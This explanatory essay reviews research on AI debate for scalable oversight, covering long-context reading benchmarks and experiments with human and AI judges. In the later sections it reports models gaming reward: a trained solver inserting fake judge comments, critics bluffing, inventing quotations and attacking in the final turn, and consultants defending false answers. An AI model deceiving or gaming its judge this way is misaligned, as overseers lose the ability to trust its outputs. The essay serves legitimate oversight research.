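A model gets the whole book and one claim at a time. It earns credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so guessing scores 25%. Under this rule, some lucky answers earn no credit. For example, one model rejected the true claim about Nusis, saying the key hadn't come from a certain chest, but it didn't raise that objection to the false claim, which mentions the same chest.

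New readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the difference, because the first is for single claims and the second is for pairs. GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, about 21 points below the readers.

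Its mistakes also followed an odd pattern. A person who remembered some events perfectly and guessed about the rest, and who did as well as GPT-4o on single claims, would get about 65% of the pairs right. If GPT-4o's verdicts on the two claims in a pair had nothing to do with each other, it would get

0.775 × 0.759 ≈ 59%.

Its actual score was a little below even that. It judged the two claims much as if they had been about different events.

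Readers judged how much of the book someone would need to check each of 121 pairs. For 12% it was a sentence or two, for 40% a longer passage, and for 48% the whole book. The six commercial models in the study got an average of 60% of the pairs right in the first group, 48% in the second and 42% in the third. GPT-4 Turbo got only 40% of all the pairs right, though it had scored 100% on plain needle tests of about the same length.

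One claim about Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance*, that a ghost named Clover is benevolent, illustrates what the models were missing. Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit, so anyone who has read the book would agree with the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked it false because the novel never explicitly calls Clover benevolent. A judge who hadn't read the book might well find that objection reasonable.

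Models often gave wrong explanations for correct verdicts. Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read. When the verdict was correct, the explanation was wrong 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of GPT-4o's explanations quoted a sentence that isn't in the book. Software that verifies quotes would have caught this, but not Claude 3 Opus's mistake on another book, where it put a real event in the wrong scene.

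*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best score had risen to 67.4% by February 2025, set by OpenAI's o1-preview. That was still far below human readers, but o1-preview dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Questions about real documents

Other benchmarks use questions people wrote about real documents, such as reports and court cases. LongBench v2 has 503 difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to about two million words, including long conversations and computer code. One question requires the model to translate a sentence of Kalamang, a small language of Indonesia, using a grammar of about a million characters.

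AA-LCR, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions on sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens. For one question, the model gets four documents and must rank industries by their consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting. LOONG has 1,600 questions, each about several financial reports, legal cases or academic papers in English or Chinese. For one of these, the model must work out which of three papers cite one another.

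*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports recent scores for all three benchmarks. Given the full documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on AA-LCR and the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%. On LOONG, which gives partial credit, they averaged 79% and 70%, but only 44% and 39% of their answers were perfect. Their baseline scores on LongBench v2 were 71% and 68%.

Smaller models score much lower. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B, an open model, scored about 49% on both LongBench v2 and AA-LCR. After they trained it on roughly 14,000 examples of finding, combining and reasoning about scattered evidence, it scored 54% on LongBench v2 and 56% on AA-LCR.

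A model that answers four out of five AA-LCR questions correctly knows far more about the documents than a judge who hasn't opened them. But the LOONG results suggest that it often misses part of the answer when the evidence comes from several documents. Belcak and colleagues didn't test people on the same documents and questions, so we can't tell from their scores whether the models read better or worse than a patient person.

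### Answer keys that need no reader

People who have just read the right book are hard to find, and the claims they write become less useful as a test if developers train on them. NoCha keeps most of its claims private, partly for this reason. Pham and colleagues had models write the claims instead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them from whole books, only 27% of a sample of 52 had no faults. Many were duplicates or came with explanations that cited the wrong chapters, and about 12% were invalid, often because a supposedly false claim was true. When models outlined each chapter first and then wrote claims from the outlines, 83% of a sample of 66 had no faults. These claims cost about five cents each, compared with $1.70 for a human-written one.

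However, an answer key written from outlines can only test what the outlines contain. Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 16,000 of their claims. Its score on new claims of the same kind rose from 28% to 76%, but its score on NoCha rose only from 17% to 32%, not far above guessing. They think this is because NoCha's claims often depend on details that an outline leaves out. Wu and colleagues' summaries of summaries lost details in the same way.

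Xu and colleagues build questions from several web pages about similar people, such as basketball players. A language model picks out facts like each player's birth year and the year of their first championship, then writes a question such as which player was youngest when they first won. No page states the answer, so the model being tested has to calculate an age for every player, and missing one page may be enough to make its answer wrong.

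Answers that a program calculates are more reliable still. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) uses text with no meaning. In the basic version of its alphabetical task, a program generates about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or about 128,000 tokens. The model has to find the only place where five neighbouring strings are in alphabetical order.

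### Length and difficulty

Because a program writes the lists, Jain and Velingker could make the task harder without making the text longer. In one version they added eight near misses, each of which would be in order if two neighbouring strings were swapped. In another they put the same kind of near misses close to the correct answer instead of scattering them through the list. The table gives the results with reasoning set to high.

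| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with near misses close to the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest run of strings in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |

Eight near misses in a list of 26,000 strings ruined every model's score, but only when they were far apart. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of near misses stands out from the random strings around it and leads the model to the right area.

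Finding the longest run is also difficult because it requires checking the whole text, just as a reader must check a whole novel to confirm that no letter ever arrives.

The models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens. They could write at most 16,000, including their reasoning. When GPT-5.4 could write 128,000, its score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 of them into a text with the same number of tokens. The low scores in the table therefore partly reflect how much checking a task requires, and a higher token limit would raise some of them. But GPT-5.4 always scored lower on the harder versions than on the basic one, however much it could write.

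Near misses also lowered scores much less in lists of words from real documents. Claude's score fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%, and Gemini's rose from 6% to 11%. Perhaps ordinary writing already contains so many near misses that eight more make little difference. As with most needle tests, a judge could solve any of these puzzles in seconds with a few lines of code.

To see what makes more natural questions hard, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing datasets, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured three things besides length:

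scope = evidence ÷ whole text

dispersion = other text between the first and last pieces of evidence ÷ all other text

depth = number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the one before.

To say which of two films came out first, for example, a model must look up two dates and compare them. Neither date depends on the other, so the depth is two. If one date is on the first page and the other on the last, the dispersion is close to one, even though the scope is tiny.

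Qin and colleagues then estimated how each property affected the scores of four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while holding the other properties constant. Scores were lower at a property's 75th percentile within each dataset than at its 25th, by 2.1 points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. The models scored 6.5 points lower on questions high in both scope and dispersion than on questions low in both.

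These effects are real but small, and none of them accounts for most of the models' failures. Qin and colleagues estimate that scores in longer texts drop by 2.0 points when the evidence is widely dispersed and by 1.1 when it is closer together, although they describe the fall for dispersed evidence as sharp. Imprecise measurement may hide part of the effect, since the two models that estimated depth agreed on only 66% of the questions. The comparisons were also within datasets, where questions tend to resemble each other.

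The study is observational, so something else about the questions could explain the differences. A better test, which Qin and colleagues suggest as future work, would keep the question and evidence the same and change only the surrounding text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* had already reported a small experiment of this kind, using four collections of short stories. Models judged the same claims with either the relevant story alone, about 21,000 tokens on average, or the whole collection, about 129,000. Claude 3 Opus got up to 44.5 percentage points fewer pairs right with the whole collection, while the two Gemini models did about equally well either way. For some models, at least in 2024, irrelevant text alone greatly reduced accuracy.

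The most useful number for oversight in Qin and colleagues' work may be the median scope, which is 0.66%. In a text of the median length, this comes to

103,000 × 0.0066 ≈ 680 tokens,

or about 500 words. A judge could read that in a couple of minutes if somebody pointed to the right places.

But the way Qin and colleagues chose their questions favours those with short evidence. If a dataset didn't already identify the evidence for a question, they retrieved likely passages and kept the question only if a model could answer it correctly three times from those passages alone. A question about slowly building resentment would probably fail this test.

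### Answering without holding the whole text

If the evidence is usually so short, a model may not need to read the whole text. Belcak and colleagues tested this by storing each text in files and giving the model the question and some simple commands instead of the text. The model could search the files for words or phrases and read up to 8,000 characters at a time, and was told to read only what it needed.

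For the question about infringements, the model searched for terms such as "infringement notices" and "enforceable undertakings". It narrowed the search to one report and read a short passage, which says that airlines had 12 infringements in 30 years and the accommodation industry had four.

When a conversation grew too long, the model wrote down its progress and the evidence it had found. A new conversation then began with only the question and these notes. In most tests, the strictest setting limited each conversation to 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words. The table compares this setting with the baseline.

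| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, baseline | Claude Opus 4.5, selective reading | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| LOONG, average score | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| LOONG, perfect answers | 38.9% | 53.4% | 44.4% | 51.9% |
| Counting-Stars, all 32 numbers in a text correct | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |

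Selective reading did as well as the baseline or better in almost every case, and the typical question required at most one fresh start. AA-LCR and LOONG are the most informative tests. On LongBench v2, the models seem to have read selectively in the baseline too, since Claude took in an average of only about 35,000 new tokens per question and GPT about 18,000, while some of the texts run to two million words.

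Belcak and colleagues also report gains of 23 to 33 points on RULER and BABILong, which hides short facts in the text of books. These comparisons are less fair to Claude Opus 4.5 because some texts were longer than its context window of 200,000 tokens.

Models did worse on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each combine facts from two to 15 Wikipedia articles, when they could keep less of what they had read in view. They always had to search for the articles. Claude scored 81% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90% when they could keep everything they had read. When they had to replace older material with notes, their scores were one to four points lower at every limit on how much they could keep.

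Notes always leave something out. Belcak and colleagues describe a model that tosses a coin many times and later has to say how one of the tosses came out. It will eventually fail if it has only its notes, but not if it can look up a complete record. They conclude that the tasks in their study don't require long contexts, but acknowledge that others might.

An experimenter who wants a well-informed debater should probably let it search the text as well as read it. On AA-LCR, Claude Opus 4.5 got 35 questions out of 100 wrong with the documents in its context window, and 16 wrong with search commands. Without search, the judge in a hidden-text experiment would face a much worse reader than the same model could be.

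### A judge with the same tools

These results also weaken the argument from word counts. With the full documents, GPT-5.6 Sol took in about 94,000 tokens per AA-LCR question. With selective reading, it took in about 11,000 new tokens, including instructions and other overhead. At 240 words a minute, a person would need

94,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 294 minutes

for the first and

11,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 34 minutes

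for the second. Half an hour is a long time to spend on one question, but it is realistic for an important one, whereas hardly anyone would spend five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was less economical and took in about 29,000 tokens, which would take a person an hour and a half.

A judge who has the model's answer and a record of its searches could probably check the answer faster than that. The judge could read the passages the model relied on, then run a few more searches to see whether it had missed anything. For the question about infringements, the judge would look for other industries with a record of offences.

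Hidden-text experiments don't allow any of this, so they may put the judge at a greater disadvantage than length alone would. An experimenter could measure the difference by giving judges the whole text, a search function and half an hour.

But Belcak and colleagues tested models, not people, and the models needed search skills to get by with reading little. They had to think of the right search terms, recognise a relevant line among many irrelevant ones and know when to stop. People may be slower or worse at this, in which case the judge's disadvantage would come partly from a lack of skill, even though the text was available.

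Selective reading may also work less well for novels. *One Thousand and One Pairs* reports an early version of Belcak and colleagues' comparison on NoCha, a test they didn't use. A program ranked excerpts from each book by how well their words matched the claim, and GPT-4o read the top 50, about 17% of the book on average. It got 51% of the pairs right this way and 58% when it read the whole book.

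With these excerpts, it scored 73% on claims that depended on a sentence or two (though from only 15 pairs) and 41% on claims that depended on the whole book. With just five excerpts, it scored 26% on the second group, no better than guessing. A model that could search again after reading the first results would surely have done better. But it is less clear what the model should search for when the claim is that Clover is benevolent. Searching for her name would return every scene she appears in, and the reader would still have to decide whether those scenes, taken together, show her to be benevolent.

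## Do the results hold when the judge lacks skill rather than information?

An experimenter can create a skill gap by showing the judge everything the debaters see and using debaters that are better at the task. The unaided baseline is then the judge's own attempt at the problem, and debate is useful only if the judge does better with the arguments. When the judge can't see a story, the baseline is little more than guessing, so almost any honest information about the story will help.

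### Nine tasks, with and without hidden articles

Kenton and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ran the same protocols on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. In three tasks, they hid a text from the judge: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a graduate-level science question. They hid nothing in five others, which used the science questions without the explanation, exam questions from MMLU, school maths problems, logic puzzles, and questions about common misconceptions. The ninth task had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

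Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. Each wrote four versions of every argument and picked the most persuasive. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without any article.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, nothing hidden |
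|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

All four judges did best when they could read the article, so even a weak model got more from the article than from a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for the tasks that hid nothing from the judge. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no skill gap. They conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none. Even the improvement for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing four judges would require a p-value below about 0.013. Debate also didn't differ significantly from the judge alone on the questions with images.

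Debate beat consultancy whether or not an article was hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could have done just as well alone, beating consultancy may only mean that debate does less harm.

The researchers also compared five debaters of different strengths. On the hidden-article tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found, though the effect was smaller. On the other text tasks, the debaters differed less, both in how often they won and in how accurate the judge was. This is probably because a judge who can see the whole problem depends much less on the debaters than one who needs them to reveal what an article says. Someone who repeated the experiment with seven models and described it on an internet forum also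 found that more persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate when nothing was hidden.

In another version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. A judge who heard only from this model was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent arguing back, the judge was much better at rejecting the wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting the right ones. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall with debate as without it, and the weaker judges were less accurate with it. Someone who wants to use the verdicts for training may still prefer debate, because it rewards fewer of the model's mistakes.

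Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were poorly prepared, because developers train models to answer questions and the models have probably judged few debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step either made no significant difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

### A test proposed in advance

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues also spent a few weeks trying debate on several other datasets, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate didn't make the judge more accurate than it was alone. Models weaker than GPT-4 couldn't judge the debates well. When GPT-4 judged copies of itself, the transcript mostly added noise if GPT-4 already did well on the questions. If it did badly, the debaters didn't know enough to make a sound case.

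A critic on an internet forum objected that the published paper presented its success too broadly. The critic argued that hiding a passage from the judge seems to assume that the AI and the judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know, which may be true of future systems but is far from certain. The critic thought physics questions would be a more natural test, with a notably weaker model as the judge and that model's own answers as the baseline.

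One of the researchers largely agreed that debate needed testing elsewhere, but didn't take the failed trials as strong evidence against it. The trials were short, involved no training, and tested whether a model could improve itself, whereas oversight needs a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model. The researcher suggested that once GPT-5 existed, somebody should have GPT-4 judge its debates, with nothing hidden from GPT-4, on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4. If the debates didn't make GPT-4 more accurate, the researcher would think less of debate.

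This commitment was useful because it specified, before anyone had seen the data, a result that would count against the method. Nobody seems to have run exactly this test, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes close. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, judged debates about recent science and technology between copies of the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy was 86.4% before the debates and 84.8% afterwards, not a significant change.

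The study doesn't meet the researcher's condition, though its result looks bad for debate. It didn't measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions itself, and since GPT-4o already got 86% right, Claude could have scored at most 14 points higher. A fairer test would need questions that the judge usually gets wrong and the debaters usually get right.

### Non-programmers judging code

Some researchers tried to create a much larger skill gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge answers about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the correct output. The judges saw all the code and could search the web. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers, and the researchers tested both debate and consultancy.

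They ran two pilots, each with five judges who had taken part in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Every judge did two debates and two consultancies, so each pilot had only ten of each. GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about the kind of functions used in job interviews in the second.

The researchers then dropped the project because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. One function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in a text. It returns 0 for "Hello world", but a consultant had to argue that it returns 1. When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant said that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. Another consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5, and in a debate, a model admitted that its own answer was implausible.

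Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions mentioned misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. They also gave the dishonest side a falsified record of the program's steps to make its case more concrete, but it still made obvious mistakes. On the harder questions, the models arguing for the right answer also made too many mistakes.

The researchers don't count any of this against debate. They reason that if judges do well even in consultancy, where nobody challenges a false argument, the models aren't persuasive enough to pose the problem debate is supposed to solve. This is sensible, but it means the pilots aren't evidence for debate either.

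The skill gap was also smaller than intended. A person who can't write a program may still be able to follow a short one, and one judge reported working through a calculation step by step and arriving at one of the two answers without needing either debater.

### Giving only the debaters a calculator

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used tools to widen the gap between the judge and the debaters. They took 100 school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The judge was GPT-4o mini, without a calculator. The debaters were larger models, some of which had a calculator.

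Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its own answer, a judge who always believed it would be right more than 90% of the time, because the model usually chose the correct solution. But that judge would not be overseeing the model at all. The paper instead measures how much more reward a model would get for defending the right answer than for defending the wrong one.

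When the judge works alone, or reads a debate in which both sides write at the same time, what the judge reads doesn't depend on which side the researchers are scoring. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer, their score then simplifies to

2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2.

The judge alone scored 1.235, equivalent to an average p of about 81%. Debates of this kind scored 1.383 and 1.423, or 85% and 86%. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, far below the judge alone, so questioning a consultant left the judge much easier to mislead. A single argument with no questions scored 1.229, about the same as the judge alone.

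Debate helped slightly, but the calculator probably had little to do with it. The researchers had Claude write the wrong solutions. Because the debaters would have calculators, they told it to avoid simple arithmetic errors and instead misunderstand the problem or use the wrong method. A calculator can't expose those mistakes. The gain of four or five points more likely came from the debaters being better models, and that figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 questions and one judge.

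### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used harder problems and a different kind of debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and decides whether to agree. The two then exchange arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

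The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers later added competition maths in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the change in accuracy from consultancy to debate.

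| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.3 (not significant) |
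| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 | +2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | +5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | +1.5 (not significant) |

The puzzle results are the best evidence so far that debate can help across a large skill gap. By itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%, the sort of difference the researcher's proposed test required. Gemini 3 Flash judged solutions far better when it saw a debate than when it saw only the solution.

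The maths results are less impressive than they look in the last column. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but only because the consultant's arguments made it worse. It did no better with debate than when it saw only the solution. Compared with seeing only the solution, debate helped the larger Qwen models modestly and hurt the smaller ones.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps on two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the original five pairings, both conditions held in the three where debate worked and failed in the other two.

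The skill gap between debaters and judge didn't predict whether debate would help. On the programming tasks, the smaller Qwen debater outscored its judge by 13 percentage points and debate brought no gain, while the larger one outscored its judge by about nine points and debate helped a lot.

To see whether judges checked the objections, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in at least 78% of these transcripts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

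Even the judges that benefited may have been following the critic more than checking it. On the programming and maths problems, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues themselves suspect that the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said.

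This matters because their critic had no reason to mislead anyone. A commenter on the update objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, and that the format was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. A judge who defers to the critic will get good results if the critic is honest, but could do very badly if the critic is rewarded for winning.

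The commenter also worried that macro-F1 was biased towards debate, since it favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly between correct and incorrect. The researchers had chosen it because accuracy gives too high a score to a judge who always agrees with the proposer. When proposers are right 60.8% of the time, such a judge scores 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.38 on macro-F1. The accuracy figures in the table, which the researchers supplied in reply, show the same pattern with smaller gains.

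### People judging unfamiliar science

The Kenton, Sudhir and Elasky studies all used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also collected 507 judgments from people, and hid no text from them. The questions covered ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The right answer was that the government banned them, which held back an existing market, and the wrong one was that it funded early research and then lost interest.

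Each person picked an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked reliably. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy isn't high. With 92 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started unusually low. Participants overall got 48.5% right before reading anything, and measured from that figure, the gain is about nine points instead of 16.

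Combining people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answers brought no further gain.

AI judges started with far more knowledge of the subjects, and debate helped only some of them.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
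| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The researchers also gave the judges a true or false belief about each subject in their instructions, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made no real difference to GPT-5.2. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons.

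The experiment tests a skill gap less directly than it seems to. The questions require facts and very little reasoning, and a person could settle most of them by reading a reliable article. The participants mainly lacked information, like judges who can't see a story, except that the model had learned the information in training instead of reading it in a file. They also had no verified quotes, so they had to decide which debater to believe. That may be why they gained less than the human judges in hidden-text experiments.

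### Training models by debate

Reward hacking happens when a model in training learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. Two projects in 2026 studied this in debates about maths problems that the judge could see in full.

In one of them, described on an internet forum, researchers trained Qwen3-30B to write solutions and to criticise them, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions became more accurate than without a critic, but less accurate than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when no reply was possible. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver kept improving, apparently because correct solutions were still the most likely to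 be accepted. The published curves come from a single training run for each protocol.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers.

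Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The peak itself was only a little higher. On problems not used in training, accuracy reached 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed

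(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the distance. (This differs from the gap recovered in hidden-text experiments, because it measures how well the solver learned, not how often the judge was right.) Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the lasting accuracy. In a task without known answers, nobody could tell when the solver had reached its peak, so nobody would know when to stop training.

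This result depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge preferred long arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them in some way.

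They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed a great deal and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. Replies may therefore matter most when a judge can't work out the answer alone, which is rare with short stories that contain quotable evidence.

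One key difference between the projects, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems when training began. They think this is why that project's researchers limited how much it could reason. The projects also differed in their models, judges and instructions, so it isn't clear why the judge's verdicts got so much worse in one than in the other. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with another form of debate on long reasoning tasks and report that it failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

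The skill gap in the Gemini experiment was also small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, compared with 75% for the solver at its peak.

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because some judges had more room to improve than others. Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored 48% alone, so it could hardly do worse with a debate. Most of the AI judges in the study of unfamiliar science scored above 84% before reading anything. For these judges, a debate can add only a few points and gives a persuasive model many chances to talk them out of a correct answer. But Gemma 3 4B had plenty of room to improve and still fell to 47.5%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

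Gemma's result fits the suggestion that a judge must be neither too weak to follow the arguments nor so capable that it doesn't need them. The 2024 results also fit, as do most of the results with AI judges in the study of unfamiliar science. But the researchers worked out which judges were in the right range after seeing the results. They would need to predict which judges are in that range for new pairs of models before anyone could rely on the suggestion.

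The rules for the debaters also matter. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates, one side always defended a wrong answer, while the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could say what they believed. An honest critic can pass on a correct verdict even to a judge who doesn't fully understand it. This may partly explain the larger gains in Elasky and colleagues' study, as may its harder problems and newer models. Testing both setups with the same models and problems would show how much of the gain remains when critics must argue to win rather than say what they believe.

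The type of evidence available probably matters most. In a hidden-text debate, software can confirm a quote, and the judge often needs only to read it. When human judges chose wrong answers in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the usual cause was that the honest debater had left out a good quote. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that a judge can also fail to use decisive evidence it already has. They examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their best judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

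In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tested how hard it is to convince a judge like this of the truth. They rewarded a critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so accurately. They then rewarded a critic based on the same model for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, and it improved only slowly.

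## What does reasoning beyond human ability have that a long text lacks?

In a debate about a story, knowing the right answer is nearly enough to convince the judge of it, because a debater who knows the decisive passage can show it to the judge, who will understand it. There are several reasons to expect this not to hold for superhuman reasoning.

### Reading time and understanding

Suppose somebody asks whether any letter in a million-word archive mentions a dog. Reading the archive takes 69 hours, but anyone who can read could find the answer.

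One comparison is the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's model Claude settled in December 2026. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the problem starts from a basic fact about linear operators, which move every point of a space according to a regular rule, for example by stretching or turning the whole space. If the space has finitely many dimensions and its coordinates are complex numbers, the operator always maps some line into itself.

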